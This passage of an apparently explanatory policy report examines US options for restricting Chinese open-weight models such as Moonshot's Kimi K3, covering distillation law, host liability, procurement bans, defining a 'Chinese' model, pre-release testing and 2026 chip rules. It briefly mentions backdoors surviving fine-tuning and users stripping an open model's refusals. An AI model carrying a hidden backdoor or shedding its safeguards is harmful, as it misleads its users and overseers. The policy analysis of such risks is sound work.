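It is also uncertain whether this law covers distillation. The Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik notes that the legal status of distillation is less clear than that of ordinary trade-secret theft. A trade secret has to be secret, but Anthropic was selling Claude's answers to customers. The government could argue that Moonshot used fraudulent accounts to get material that Anthropic had tried to keep from it, but that would stretch a law that fits Ding's case much better.

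### Making hosts liable

Congress or a state could make American hosts pay for harm done with the models they run. Even without a new law, a victim could sue a host for negligence, but would have to show that the host's carelessness had caused the harm. That would be hard if nobody could tell which model an attacker had used.

Liability would give hosts a reason to screen requests. The hosting company Together, for example, ran K3 without the biology filter that Moonshot used on its own service. Liability would not affect people who run the weights privately, and it would mostly not reach foreign hosts.

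Liability would also have less effect on small hosts than on large ones. Suppose hosting K3 carries a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of contributing to a $5 billion disaster. A company that could pay the full amount has an expected cost of $5 million a year, so it would probably add strong filters or drop the model. A host with only $10 million to lose has an expected cost of $10,000 a year and might do nothing. Careless customers would then move to the small host, unless the law also required hosts to carry enough insurance.

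A liability rule for Chinese models alone would make little sense as protection against misuse, because someone could commit the same crime with an American open-weight model of similar ability.

### Government purchasing and official warnings

The federal government has the most freedom in deciding what its own staff and suppliers may use. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 already keeps models from DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer, out of the Defense Department, with case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. Contractors also may not use the banned AI in their work on defence or intelligence contracts, according to the law firm Freshfields.

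It is less clear how far the act goes beyond DeepSeek. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the act as also covering systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War, said in July that Congress had restricted only DeepSeek. The summary in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* fits his reading better, since it defines the banned AI by its link to DeepSeek or High Flyer and puts other foreign companies in a separate category.

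*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, by the newsletter writer Zhou Zhou (2026), describes two proposals in Congress that would go further. The Senate's draft of the next defence act would bar the Defense Department from buying or using models from Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and seven other named Chinese developers. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would apply to the whole federal government. Agencies would have to remove models from "foreign entities of concern" and stop buying software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

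Both proposals would let private companies use K3 for private customers. They would still protect government data and systems, for which the government is directly responsible. A ministry or army that fears a backdoor can choose another supplier without first proving that the backdoor exists.

In July, the administration was considering official warnings. These have a wider reach because an agency can address them to anyone, but nobody has to obey them.

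### How uncertainty deters companies

A company may avoid a legal product because it fears a ban. Suppose that using Kimi saves a business $400,000 a year, but replacing it in a hurry would cost $2 million. If the business thinks there is a 10% chance of a ban within the year, its expected loss is $200,000 and Kimi is still worth using. If a government warning raises that estimate to 25%, the expected loss rises to $500,000 and the business does better to choose something else, even though no rule has changed.

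Dean Ball predicted a strategy that would work this way. It takes the government little effort and is hard to challenge, because a company has little to sue over when an official only hints at a rule. For the same reason, the government never has to show that the model is dangerous.

Purchasing bans have a similar effect outside the government. A software company that sells to both federal agencies and private customers would have to keep two versions of its product to offer Kimi to its private customers. Many would find it simpler to drop Kimi altogether. The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that experts expected the government's ban on DeepSeek to affect software firms and cloud providers this way.

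Four months of threats had not removed Chinese models from American business by November. The House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee found the models "already widely used across the American economy", though often hard to track. The finding doesn't show how many companies avoided them because of the threats, and banks and defence contractors probably reacted more strongly than start-ups.

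The committees see this spread as a reason to act early. They compare it to the spread of Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Removing the equipment later cost billions of dollars. Replacing a model is usually much easier than replacing equipment on thousands of towers, so the comparison is strongest for companies that have built many products around one model.

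### What makes a model Chinese

Any rule against Chinese models has to define them, which Bedor thinks is very hard. A law could define them by who developed the model, where it runs or which other models it came from, and these definitions give different results.

| Case | By developer | By location | By derivation, as in the Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3 on an American host | Chinese | American | Chinese |
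| An American company's fine-tune of K3 | Disputed | American, if it runs there | Chinese |
| A Chinese model partly trained on Claude's answers | Chinese | Depends on the host | Chinese, because of its developer |

The first case is the easiest. Moonshot's K3 behaves the same when it is hosted in Virginia, but the location matters for customers' data. A rule meant to protect that data could therefore allow the Virginia copy and ban Moonshot's own service.

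A Chinese model fine-tuned by an American company is harder to classify. Cursor built its programming model on top of Kimi and could fairly say that it developed the result. The Senate draft would still cover Cursor's model as a "derivative model", which Zhou Zhou explains as one whose weights, parameters or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model. Fine-tuning, compressing a model or merging it with another all count. Without this rule, anyone could turn K3 into an American model with a few hours of extra training. But the rule would also cover a model that an American company had carefully corrected and tested.

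For the third case, suppose Moonshot did train K3 partly on Claude's answers. K3 would then be partly derived from an American model, but it would still be Moonshot's product, and the Senate draft would treat it as Chinese. This is less of a puzzle than Bedor suggests, because a law can define a model as Chinese if it has even one Chinese ancestor, regardless of any American ones.

The same approach causes more trouble for American developers because the draft also counts distillation. Whether Thinking Machines' use of data from Kimi K2.5 makes its Inkling model a Chinese derivative depends on what "substantially" means. If a developer uses 500 million tokens of Kimi's answers, a regulator could defend calling that 0.005% of a 10-trillion-token training run or 5% of the later training, if that stage used 10 billion tokens.

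Enforcement would also be difficult. An investigator with both sets of weights could easily recognise a fine-tuned version of Kimi, because most of the weights would be nearly the same. But a separate model trained on Kimi's answers would have entirely different weights, so the investigator would need the developer's training records.

Restriction is still possible, but Bedor's question shows that no single definition of a Chinese model will suit every purpose. If the concern is a backdoor, the model's ancestry matters because a backdoor can survive fine-tuning. If the aim is to punish Moonshot, payments to the company matter. If the concern is hacking or biological weapons, the model's capabilities matter and its nationality is almost irrelevant.

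### Mandatory testing

Amodei's objection to a ban on business use is that criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The same objection applies to purchasing rules and mostly to sanctions. It applies a little less well to rules on hosting, because K3 needs a data-centre server and some criminals would find an American one convenient, but they could rent one elsewhere or steal access to one.

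Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be required to pass through testing before release. The tests would check for dangerous hacking and biological abilities and for misalignment. Less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Requiring these tests in the United States would probably take an act of Congress. In July, Axios reported that the administration was still working out what detailed safety standards should look like.

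Testing before release could keep developers from publishing very dangerous models without restricting harmless open ones. Since users can remove an open model's refusals, testers should remove them too before measuring what it can do, or the results won't be useful. A closed model with the same abilities might pass because its developer keeps control of its safeguards.

David Sacks and other critics object that rules like this favour rich companies. A hundred hacking attempts like Kimi K3.1 Pro's $42 break-in would cost about $4,200, which is little compared with the cost of training. Specialist staff and laboratory studies cost far more than the hacking tests, and delay may be the greatest burden. Moonshot replaced K3 after 99 days, so 60 days of testing would have taken up more than half of K3's time as the company's best model.

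An exemption for weaker models protects universities and most start-ups, but not a small company trying to catch up with OpenAI. Governments could help by doing the tests for free and setting themselves a short deadline. CAISI and UK AISI showed with K3 that government testers can publish useful preliminary results within a week of a model's announcement.

The companies disagree about how strict the law should be. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports and penalties. According to Axios, OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without these requirements. Repeated tests make more sense for a closed model, because its developer can change or withdraw it after a bad result. Retesting K3 would still help warn its users and people who need to defend against it.

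The more serious objection is that American law can't make Moonshot submit a model for testing before it publishes the weights in China. The US government could forbid American hosts from offering an untested model and order Hugging Face to remove it, but the developer could still post the weights on a foreign site. Amodei accepts this, and says testing would have to be global and that "even the CCP would need to be on board". He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because the Chinese government also has reason to fear AI-assisted biological weapons.

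Some signs suggest he could be right. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of its hacking ability, Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training, and China proposed export controls on AI hacking tools. But Chinese companies and officials made these decisions themselves, and none of the decisions gave a foreign tester the power to stop a release. Each government would also worry that the other was using tests to learn its secrets.

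Until there is an agreement, the United States can test foreign models once they are available and restrict particular uses. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler 2026) recommends this approach over banning Chinese models or ignoring the risks. The approach would give hospitals, banks and power companies better information about which models to avoid, but it would not prevent a dangerous release.

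### What the government did between July and December 2026

When the Commerce Department confirmed its chip investigation in July, an official told The Information that discussions about adding Moonshot to the Entity List were preliminary. In mid-October, Zhou Zhou found that the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. Moonshot was not among the companies Commerce listed in November.

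| Date | Action | Direct effect on private American use of K3 |
|---|---|---|
| July | Chip investigation; threats of sanctions and listing | None |
| 29 September | Voluntary White House accord | None |
| 1 October | China FIREWALL Act introduced in the House | None; would cover federal agencies and their suppliers |
| 19 October | Sanctions over stolen Google secrets | None |
| 19 November | New rule on remote access to chips | None; could slow later Chinese models |
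| 20 November | House committees' report on Chinese models | None; recommendations only |
| 25 November | Seven chip-related Entity List additions | None |

The most important step was the chip rule that took effect on 19 November. It targets Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad, such as Moonshot's alleged use in Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The firm adds that the rule applies worldwide and data centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

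"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 15,840. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, close to the 750 given in Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026).

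That many chips could hold 38 copies of K3, but they would be poorly suited to training its successor. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for every token. If K3 was trained on 30 trillion tokens, which is only a guess, training its 104 billion active parameters took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would need about two years to do that. Moonshot could stay under the limit by renting from several data centres that aren't linked, but training one large model requires chips that constantly exchange data. The rule therefore restricts training much more than it restricts serving customers.

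Radar Digital reports that Moonshot has been looking for European suppliers and considering Chinese processors, and that its next main model, Kimi K4, may not arrive until mid-2027. Using Chinese processors would avoid the rule, if Moonshot could get enough of them, but moving to a European data centre that used American chips would not.

The rule also removed the only export category written specifically for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The category would have controlled certain American weights going abroad, so removing it did not affect K3. The government dropped this control in the same month that it tightened access to chips.

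The November Entity List additions were also about chips. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies one of the seven companies as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models. The listing did not restrict anyone's use of Qwen.

American companies took their own measures against copying. According to Zhou Zhou, Anthropic said in October that new safeguards meant outsiders could extract 90% to 99% less of Claude's reasoning. Sacks suggested that such defences could reduce the need for the government to intervene. These defences can't recover what Moonshot has already copied, but unlike most of the legal measures, they don't require anyone to decide which models are Chinese.

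The voluntary accord of 29 September doesn't apply to Moonshot or other foreign open-weight developers. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Meta and Nvidia publish open models, so the accord does cover some open-weight developers.

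In the November elections, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. The elections didn't change the law on K3, and Democrats are divided over Chinese models. Josh Gottheimer, one of the two sponsors of the China FIREWALL Act, is a Democrat.

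The China FIREWALL Act will lapse in January if the current Congress doesn't pass it, and its sponsors would then have to start again. The defence bill has better prospects because Congress passes one every year. By mid-October the full House had approved its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions. A new House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), had not become law as of 8 December.
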